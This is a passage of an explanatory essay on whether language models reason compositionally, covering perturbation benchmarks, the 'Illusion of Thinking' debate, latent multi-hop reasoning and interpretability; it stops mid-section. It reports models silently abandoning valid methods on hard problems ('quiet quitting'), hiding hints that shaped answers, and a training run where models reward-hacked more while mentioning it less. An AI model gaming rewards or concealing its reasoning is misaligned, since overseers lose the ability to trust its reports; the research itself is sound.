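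*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, each at several strengths. The stronger models largely handled changes in format and wording, but did badly on questions they should have declined to answer, especially those with impossible premises. They may match such questions to familiar solvable ones, or they may have learned to answer whenever asked. Testers could distinguish these explanations by first asking the models whether each problem has a solution.

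### Mapping the steps

Changing a problem's surface leaves the number of steps the same. To study what happens as problems get longer, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents each problem as a computation graph, where every point is a value and arrows connect it to the values needed to compute it. For 47 × 6, we multiply 7 by 6 to get 42, write 2 and carry 4. We then multiply 4 by 6 to get 24 and add the carried 4 to get 28, so the answer is 282. The value 28 depends on all three digits, because the carry comes from multiplying 7 by 6. Longer numbers produce graphs with more points and longer chains of arrows.

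The graph also shows which parts of a problem could have appeared in the network's training data. The calculation that leads to 28 is a subgraph that also occurs in other products, such as 347 × 6. As Mirzadeh and colleagues summarise the finding, complete subgraphs appeared in the training data much more often for correct answers than for incorrect ones. We'd expect this from a network that matches stored pieces of calculations instead of working through them.

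But a network that had learned the rule imperfectly might also do best on calculations it had practised often. Common subgraphs may also be easier for other reasons, such as being shorter. A better test would compare subgraphs of the same size and difficulty that differ only in how often they occur in training. If accuracy stayed high on those that never occurred, the network would not be depending on stored pieces.

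### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, another group at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues) published the best-known test of longer problems, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
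| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, without moving any backwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks into a given order | roughly proportional to *n* |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, which have extra training in writing long chains of thought, with similar models that lack it. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move.

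On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model collapsed to about zero. This happened at around eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi.

The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, even though most were well below the token limit. This effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini.

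Shojaee and colleagues also extracted the attempted solutions from the thinking text of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the wrong attempts mostly came first. On the hardest, it found no correct solution and often stuck with an early mistake. Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help. The researchers concluded that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning.

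### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens a move, twelve disks take 4,095 moves and about 41,000 tokens, but thirteen disks take about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit. Some models also stopped partway and wrote that this was to avoid making the answer too long.

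The limit explains the failures with thirteen or more disks, cases that Shojaee and colleagues removed from their revised paper. But it can't explain a collapse at eight disks, because that puzzle takes only 255 moves. In the checker's records, the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50, which doesn't fit Lawsen's suggestion that the models were stopping early by choice.

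Lawsen's objection to the river crossings is decisive for puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. These puzzles have no solution, and the original study counted every answer to them as a failure. The revised version of the study leaves them out. But the models had mostly failed with only three pairs, and that puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, the models were very often right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could state the rule in a compact form, but not that they could apply it thousands of times, since a computer running the program would do that. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, so the models may well have memorised the solution, which is why Shojaee and colleagues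 reject programs as evidence of reasoning. A program for a newly invented puzzle would be much better evidence.

The experiment in which the models were given the algorithm is also less informative than it looks. They probably already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so the instructions added little. The Checker Jumping algorithm consists of trying possible moves and backtracking from dead ends, so the model still has to search for the solution.

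Lawsen is right that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed the 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web. If so, the models did better on the Tower of Hanoi partly because it was more familiar, which is evidence that they had not learned to plan in a general way.

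### How small errors add up

Suppose a network applies the right rule but occasionally makes a mistake. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing *M* moves without an error is *p*ᴹ. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. The chance of getting them all right is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%, at 99.9% accuracy per move, and about 90% at 99.99%.

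| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | effectively 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. At 99% accuracy per move, that chance falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight, even though the network is just as reliable on each move. A sudden drop in success therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has failed to learn the rule.

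Shojaee and colleagues reply that randomness in choosing tokens was not the cause. In their test, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with the usual random choice, but none when it always picked its most probable token. This rules out one source of errors, but errors from other sources can still accumulate. If the most probable move is wrong once in every hundred moves, a long solution will still usually fail.

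The positions of the first errors are better evidence that something else went wrong. With twelve disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50, which suggests an accuracy of about 98% per move or lower. At 98%, it would have solved only 53% of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. With ten disks, it made more than 100 correct moves before its first error. So its accuracy per move was not constant and seems to have been lower on the largest puzzles. These are rough estimates from a small number of attempts.

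If a network has learned the rule but occasionally misapplies it, its errors should be scattered, and the chance of an error on the next move should be about the same early and late in the solution and for different numbers of disks. The network should also do well when given a position from the middle of a long solution and asked only for the next move. Failing this test would be much stronger evidence that it lacks the rule than failing to complete a long solution, because errors can't accumulate over a single move.

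Systematic errors would also suggest that a network has not learned the rule. In the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi, the smallest disk first goes to the target peg if the number of disks is odd, and to the spare peg if it is even. A network that had memorised the pattern for odd numbers would make the wrong first move in every even-numbered puzzle. It could then follow the pattern, making only legal moves, and finish with the whole stack on the wrong peg.

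Later results also make a fundamental barrier less likely, although they come from other tasks and not from retests of Apple's four puzzles. The transformer that learned MicroPy from correct steps ran long programs without error, and newer language models largely overcame a similar collapse on the ZebraLogic puzzles.

### Longer strings and larger grammars

Error accumulation doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, found the same effect in a different task. They give a model a set of grammar rules and a string of symbols, and ask whether the rules can produce that string. For example:

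- S → A B
- A → C D and B → E F
- C → t43, D → t51, E → t66 and F → t72

Starting from S, we replace each letter as the rules allow and get "t43 t51 t66 t72". The string "t51 t43 t66 t72" contains the same symbols, but these rules can't produce it. In larger grammars, a letter may have many replacements, so the model has to find the relevant rules, combine them and search among the alternatives.

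A program generates new grammars at random, which makes contamination extremely unlikely. It can also vary grammar size and string length separately, whereas SCAN's length split changed only the length. The published test has 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules that replace one letter with two, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

Petty and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Most did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, on the larger grammars. The incorrect strings were of a kind that is easier to reject, made by drawing symbols at random instead of slightly altering a correct string.

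We should expect some failures at the largest sizes, because even a model that followed a correct method perfectly could run out of room to write out the steps. The number of steps in standard methods grows roughly in proportion to *G* × ℓ³, where *G* is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string. Going from 50 rules and 10 symbols to 500 rules and 50 symbols therefore multiplies the work by about 1,250.

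But a model that was following such a method should write more as the problems get harder, at least until it reaches its limit. These models eventually wrote less. In the chains of thought that Petty and colleagues could read, models often moved from a valid method on small problems to unreliable heuristics or guesses on large ones. The researchers call this "quiet quitting", because a user who sees only the final yes or no would not notice the change. (Whether the written steps actually produce the answer is a separate question.)

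When a model switches methods in this way, its success on short problems can be genuine and still be a poor guide to how it will do on long ones. Failure on long problems shows only that the model did not use a valid method there, not that it lacks one. To find out whether it could use one, testers could require it to continue with the method it used on small problems and check each step. If accuracy recovered, the model would have failed originally because it abandoned the method. If the steps were wrong, it would have had trouble carrying the method out.

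## Removing or altering the written steps

A chain of thought resembles explicit symbolic inference, but no inference engine checks that one line follows from another. When a model writes sensible steps and then a correct answer, it may have used the steps to reach the answer, or it may have computed the answer in its internal vectors without relying on the steps it wrote.

To test whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes, researchers can prevent it from writing anything before the answer and see what it still gets right. They can also let it write the steps, change them, and see whether the answer changes.

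### Two facts and no room to write

A two-hop question requires one fact to identify an intermediate item and a second fact about that item. For example, to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model needs her birth year, 1984, and that year's host, the United States. Researchers call the intermediate item, here 1984, the bridge. A model that answers immediately seems to have combined the two facts without writing anything down.

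But Johansson is American, so many training texts mention her together with the United States, and a model could name the country without identifying the year. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions that ask for a country. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove both shortcuts. Since they couldn't see most models' training data, they searched about 4.8 billion public documents and kept only questions whose first item and answer never appeared in the same document. They also deleted information from each question, for example by replacing the name with "the person", and excluded the question for any model that still answered correctly. Finally, they scored each model only on questions for which it could give both facts when asked for each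 separately.

Without these controls, scores were about three times as high. An earlier collection of questions about celebrities had the same problem. In 85% of its questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together somewhere in a single public training corpus.

With the controls, GPT-4o got 7.6% of the questions right when it answered immediately and 92.8% when it wrote out its steps. The 7.6% is a poor summary because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge, and GPT-4o scored 5.7% on those. It scored 84.5% on the 166 questions with a country as the bridge, such as what the national anthem is called in the country where a certain university is located. If the two kinds counted equally, GPT-4o's score for immediate answers would be about 45%.

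The result for countries is good evidence of latent composition, but not of a general ability to combine any two known facts. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do well on countries because their training text more often presents facts about countries together. Alternatively, a university's name may be so closely associated with its country that the first step hardly requires a separate lookup.

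OLMo 7B, a small model with public training data, allowed a cleaner test because the researchers could check every sequence it was trained on. Of the 110 questions for which it learned both facts and was unlikely to be guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some point in training. In 12 of those cases, it had learned the separate facts first. The rate is low, but no training sequence could have linked the first item directly to the answer.

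### Teaching the model invented facts

Researchers can also rule out remembered answers by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four language models facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so the models could practise combining the facts. For another 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts.

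The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and did well on the 243 combined questions when they wrote out their steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could examine gave the correct city no higher probability than a city taken at random from another question.

The network may fail because it stores Hay's birthplace in layers before the one where it identifies Hay, an explanation familiar from the grokking experiments. But if each fact were stored in a random layer, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into earlier layers and the second into later ones, but that didn't help. Neither did an additional training signal that rewarded the network for representing Hay in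 a middle layer.

The models did better when they had already learned one of the two facts. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, then asked about Scala's real attributes, such as its creator or release year, without naming the language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model got about 20% of such questions right without writing any steps. No training text could have connected Nadia with Scala's creator, so this is strong evidence that the network combined the two facts itself.

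The 20% also understates how often the model combined facts correctly, because it recalled only about 65% of the old facts. It recalled over 99% of the new ones, so it would have scored about 0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 64% if it had correctly combined every pair it recalled. It therefore succeeded on roughly 0.20 / 0.64 ≈ 31% of those pairs.

Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why a new fact combines with an old one but not with another new one. They suggest that the network learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns about Russ, whereas the two-hop question requires "Hay" as the input to another lookup. The two internal representations may not match.

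The position of the new fact may matter, since it always came first in the successful experiment. A similar pattern appeared in small networks, which could use a new fact in the first position but not in the second. To test this, researchers could teach a model an invented fact about Martin Odersky, Scala's creator, and then ask about "the creator of Scala", so that the new fact comes second. If the model failed, position would be a better explanation than whether one of the facts is old.

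Models also answered correctly when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of composition, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing lets the network learn a direct link between them. When both facts were in the prompt, a direct link could not explain the correct answers, but the model was combining facts it had been given rather than facts stored in its weights.

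### Three hops, four hops and filler

Newer models do considerably better. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested models on maths problems that they had to answer immediately, and a follow-up in January 2026 used chains of facts. A typical two-hop question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-hop question might ask for the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. The facts in each chain are unrelated, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

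| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

To interpret these scores, we need to know what a model would score if combining facts cost it nothing. Suppose it recalls each fact 95% of the time, independently of the others. It should then get 0.95² ≈ 90% of two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro's shortfall of 30 points is the cost of combining the facts. (If a model that knows one fact in a chain is also more likely to know the other, the expected score is above 90% and the cost is even larger.)

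The same calculation can show whether longer chains are harder than we should expect. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 60% means that joining two facts worked about two thirds of the time. If each additional join worked equally often, the scores would be as follows:

| Hops | Recall alone | Recall and joining | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 86% | 38% | 34% |
| 4 | 81% | 24% | near chance |

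The first join was fitted to the data, so only the last two rows are predictions. The three-hop score is close to its prediction, as we'd expect if the network used the same unreliable step twice. The four-hop score is much lower than predicted, perhaps because the network runs out of layers. But the longer questions also draw on somewhat different facts, so this evidence is only suggestive.

A more direct method is to look only at questions for which the model answers every single-hop part correctly. *Omanic* (2026) did this and found that models averaged only about 60% accuracy when they had to answer the whole question immediately. Models made fewer errors when they wrote out the steps, but errors still became more common towards the end of the chain.

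Gemini 3 Pro scored its 60% with filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without filler, it scored 46% on two-hop and 18% on three-hop questions. Filler also raised Claude Opus 4's two-hop score from 17% to 31%, and *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the maths problems from 45% to 51%. Models released before 2024 had not benefited from filler.

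Because the filler is the same whatever the question, the model can't write an intermediate result in it, so when filler helps, the reasoning is still latent. Each extra token has its own vector in every layer, which gives the network more room to compute in parallel but does not increase the number of layers. Repeating the question helps about as much as filler, possibly because each word in the second copy can be processed using the whole of the first.

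The Gemini figures are uncertain, partly because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. The tester instead began the model's reply for it and counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. The model might still have produced reasoning that the service didn't return. The tester put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at slightly under 10%. The four-hop failures are evidence against it, since a model writing hidden steps should have done well on those questions too. The questions also came from a limited number of templates, and the scores depended on which facts were used. On a set of better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's two-hop score rose to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell to 53%.

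Another test suggests that recalling facts from the weights is a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt contained tables of all the facts that might be needed, and repeated the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and over 75% of the four-hop ones. It still had to find the right entry in one table and use it to search the next, but it didn't have to recall any of the facts.

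### GPT-6 Astra and repeated layers

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can follow longer chains. In an informal test of 24 newly written questions, it did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every one. Four of the questions end with the same three steps. The model has to identify the inventor a capital's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The easiest question names the capital, Belgrade, while in the others the model has to work it out from one or more clues.

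| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Its name, Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from asking a single question 20 or 50 times, so 100% means only that Astra reliably answers that question, not every question of the same length. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so lucky guesses could account for some of the 20% in the last row. Still, the questions were new and the service reported no reasoning tokens, so the higher scores are good evidence of latent composition over several steps.

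*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth". *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) explains the rumoured design, in which the network runs some of its layers more than once. This would give Astra extra sequential steps without writing anything down, and could also help with the problem of storage order.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that reasoning without written steps improves with some architectural changes, but also as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. Repeated layers therefore may not be the main reason for the improvement.

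### Changing what the model has written

Removing the steps shows what a network can do without them. Researchers can also alter the steps a network writes to find out whether it uses them. Suppose a network is working out how many eggs are left from three boxes of twelve after five break. It writes that 3 × 12 = 36, and a researcher changes the 36 to 35 and lets it continue. If it answers 30, it used the altered line. If it answers 31, it may have computed the total separately or corrected the mistake, and the researcher has to read the rest of the text to tell which.

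In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic inserted mistakes into chains of thought, cut them short and reworded them. On some tasks the model's answer depended heavily on the text, while on others it hardly changed. Larger models depended on the text less on most of the tasks. We should expect this if larger models can do more of the combining latently, but it makes the text a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

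The written steps can also help without meaning what they appear to mean. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before giving a path, each network wrote a trace in the format of A*, a standard search algorithm. Because A* follows exact rules, a checker could determine whether every step was valid. Networks trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path.

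The researchers then trained networks on mazes paired with traces from other mazes. These networks found paths about as well as those trained on correct traces, and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. They also did better than networks trained to give only the path. So the traces helped even though they did not describe a search of the maze being solved, and they may have worked somewhat like filler.

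The content of written steps can still matter. Li and colleagues' shallow networks could track a long list of shuffles only if they could read back the rows they had written. A maze may allow more methods, since a network can learn to find a path without following the steps of A*. Testers should therefore alter the steps in the task they care about, rather than assume that a result about mazes applies to arithmetic.

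### Written steps on unfamiliar problems

If a network has learned to reason in writing, its steps should remain valid on problems unlike those in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained small transformers to apply operations to strings of letters and write out the intermediate results. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so CATS becomes PNGF. Another rotates the string, so CATS becomes ATSC.

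The networks did well on sequences of operations like those in training, but their accuracy dropped sharply on new sequences, unfamiliar string lengths and unfamiliar prompt formats. Some networks wrote plausible steps followed by a wrong answer. Others wrote the wrong steps but still got the right answer, because the two operations give the same result in either order. For example, CATS becomes NGFP both ways. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a brittle imitation of patterns in the training data.

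Critics objected that experiments on such tiny networks, trained on a handful of operations, are weak evidence about large language models. The task also has only one procedure, whereas a long chain of thought often involves trying an approach, checking it and starting again. These are good objections to the broad conclusion, but the experiment does show that writing out steps is not enough to make a network generalise. This fits Pruthi and colleagues' finding about functions in unfamiliar positions. However, Xu and colleagues' network, which also wrote out its steps, ran programs far longer than any in its training because it had practised every kind of step. The failures in the "mirage" study may therefore be due more to narrow training than to written reasoning in general.

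### What the text leaves out

Another group of tests checks whether a model mentions what influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons instead.

Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

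If a model follows a hint without mentioning it, the text is incomplete, but this is little evidence about whether the model can reason compositionally. Following a hint takes almost no computation, so the model does not need to write about it. But the model may be unable to finish a long calculation without storing intermediate results in the text.

Training can also make the text less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked at the effect on reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading instead of doing what the developers intended. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent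 during training, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Hacking-related words fell much more sharply, by 61%, so the model may also have used fewer or milder words when it did mention a hack.

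In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the change, although there was only one small run of each kind.

Even without such pressure, a model may become better at controlling what it writes. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can each increase this control. The more control a model has, the less we can learn from its text about how it found the answer.

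### Where the combining took place

We can sort these results by whether they show the network composing facts "in the weights" or "through the text." In the weights means that the network combined the facts without writing down an intermediate result. Through the text means that it needed to read back what it had written, though it still used its weights to produce each step.

| Result | Where the combining took place |
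|---|---|
| GPT-4o immediately answers questions that pass through a country | In the weights, for this kind of question |
| Llama 3 8B combines an invented fact with an old one | In the weights, though unreliably |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Astra immediately answer new chains of unrelated facts | In the weights, for short chains |
| A network tracks shuffles only if it can read back its earlier rows | Through the text |
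| A changed number in the written steps changes the answer accordingly | Through the text, at least for that step |
| A network solves mazes after writing traces that belong to other mazes | Not through the meaning of the text; the network may have composed a path in its weights or learned some other method |
| A model combines invented facts that shared a training document | Unclear, because it may have learned a direct link |
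| A model fails to mention a hint or a reward hack | Neither; this shows only that the text is incomplete |

A correct answer after a sensible chain of thought can't be placed in a single row of the table. GPT-4o's accuracy on the two-hop questions rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it wrote out the steps, so most of its correct answers depended on writing them. A tester would have to remove or alter the steps to find out whether a particular answer depended on them.

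## Looking inside the network

When a model answers without writing out any steps, researchers have none to remove or alter, so they have to examine the model's vectors. The easiest way is to read information from them with a probe.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" and kept only the vector for the full stop at the end. They then trained separate networks to reconstruct each sentence from that vector, and these networks made no errors. The vector therefore contains all the words and records who helped whom. But as with any probe, this doesn't show that the language models use the information, because separate networks reconstructed the sentences.

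To test that, researchers have to change the information and see what happens. Suppose we think a network names the capital of the state containing a city in two steps:

state = *S*(city)

capital = *C*(state)

If we run this procedure on Dallas but overwrite the state with the one for Oakland, the answer should be *C*(*S*(Oakland)), which is Sacramento. An interchange intervention is the same experiment on the network. A researcher runs the network on Oakland, copies the part of its vectors that supposedly represents the state, and pastes it into a run on Dallas. If the network then answers "Sacramento", its answer matches the procedure's. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the two answers match.

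The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two always have matching effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definition. A network that had only memorised the answer "Austin" for "Dallas" should fail the test, since it would have no intermediate representation of Texas to overwrite.

### Replacing Texas with California

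In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in for part of the model that is easier to interpret. It has 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They used the stand-in to map which features influence which others, then tested the map by changing features in the original model.

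The researchers asked Claude to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". On the map, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The map also contained a shortcut that bypassed Texas. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

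They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found using a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the question still mentioned Dallas.

This is strong evidence of latent composition in this case. The California features came from a different question, yet the model could find the capital from them as it had from the Texas features. The step from state to capital must therefore be at least partly separate from the step from city to state. That step may not be fully general, because the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly when they stood for a place that wasn't a US state.

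These results call for caution because the researchers suppressed features by pushing them to negative multiples of their usual values, which may produce states that never occur in normal use. The published examples are also successes, since the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Researchers can check an intervention by making the same change where it should have no effect. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before it had written any of the line that ended with that word. Suppressing these features there and activating features for "green" changed which final word the model was most likely to write. Making the same change at other points in the text had no effect, so the result didn't come from just disturbing the network.

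### Mechanisms that look like rules

Texas and California are familiar to the model, and it may have learned a lot about each. Other researchers have looked for mechanisms that work on arbitrary items. Yukang Yang and colleagues, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), studied how language models continue simple patterns. After "cup tree cup" and "lamp fish lamp", for example, "stone rope" should continue with "stone". The pattern is ABA, whatever the words are. Yang and colleagues describe three stages:

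1. Attention heads in early layers turn each word into an abstract label, A or B, according to which words are the same.
2. Heads in middle layers continue the pattern of labels, predicting that A comes next.
3. Heads in later layers find the word that A stands for in the current example and output it.

The researchers used interventions to identify these heads, so the evidence doesn't depend on decoding labels from the vectors. The mechanism, which nobody designed, is close to what Nicholas Shea means by a procedure that does not depend on content. But the patterns are very short, and a model could have this mechanism without being able to apply more complicated rules.

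Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, watched a mechanism of this kind develop. They trained a transformer on short programs such as

a = 7, b = 3, c = a, d = b, e = c

and asked it for the value of one variable. To find *e*, the network has to go from *e* to *c*, from *c* to *a*, and from *a* to 7, while ignoring *b* and *d*. Early in training it guessed among the numbers. It then learned a shortcut that favoured values assigned near the start of the program. Eventually it learned to follow the chain. Interventions showed that it was using its vectors as a kind of memory, with attention heads moving values from one position to another.

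This is good evidence that gradient training can produce variable binding without any built-in mechanism for it. Researchers also should not draw conclusions from a network's early mistakes, because this network relied on a shortcut at one stage of training and a general method at another. The network was small and learned only this task, so we can't infer from this result how often large language models learn such methods.

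### Addition without the schoolbook method

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that the models they studied did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than the exact procedure many people learn at school. A small share of the neurons accounted for most of the computation. Each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and made the answers that fit it more likely.

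When a network adds 47 and 35, one neuron might respond to the first number being in the forties and the second in the thirties, and make answers from 75 to 84 more likely. Another might respond to the last digits being 7 and 5, and make answers ending in 2 more likely. Neither neuron produces the answer alone, but 82 is the only number that both make more likely.

Later work found more order than the word "bag" suggests. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum and another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. This method is exact if the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive whole numbers, because only one of them ends in 5.

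Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that several language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with ten positions, 36 degrees apart, adding angles gives the last digit of a sum. For 36 + 59, the digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5, and 5 is the last digit of 95.

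These methods fall between a stored table and a general algorithm. The circle works for any pair of last digits, while a neuron that responds only to numbers in the forties doesn't help with numbers in the thousands. A model that combines the two could get almost every two-digit sum right and still fail on longer ones. Whether this counts as compositional reasoning depends on how widely each piece applies. Researchers could test this by identifying the neurons that matter for short sums and checking whether they perform the same computation in each column of a longer sum.

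### How a vector can record order

All these mechanisms need information about where each item is. The simplest way to represent several words in one vector is to add their vectors, but addition ignores order. If the vector for "boat" is (1, 2) and the vector for "house" is (3, 1), then "boat house" and "house boat" are both (4, 3), although one is a building and the other is a boat.

Paul Smolensky's tensor products solve this problem by giving each position a vector too. He calls the words fillers and the positions roles. We bind a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. Let the role "first word" be (1, 1) and the role "second word" be (1, −1).

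| | "boat house" | "house boat" |
|---|---|---|
| First word bound to its role | (1, 2, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 3, 1) |
| Second word bound to its role | (3, 1, −3, −1) | (1, 2, −1, −2) |
| Sum | (4, 3, −2, 1) | (4, 3, 2, −1) |

The sums are now different, and we can recover the words from them. For "boat house", adding the first half of the sum to the second half gives (2, 4), and dividing by two gives (1, 2), the vector for "boat". Subtracting the second half from the first and dividing by two gives (3, 1), the vector for "house". Every number in the sum depends on both words, so someone looking at the numbers one at a time would not find either word.

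McCoy and colleagues use a slightly more general formula:

*E* = *W*(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ is a filler, *r*ᵢ is its role and ⊗ is the tensor product. The matrix *W* stretches and mixes the result to fit the size of the network's vectors, and *b* shifts it by a fixed amount. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks learn to represent things this way without being designed to.

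### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

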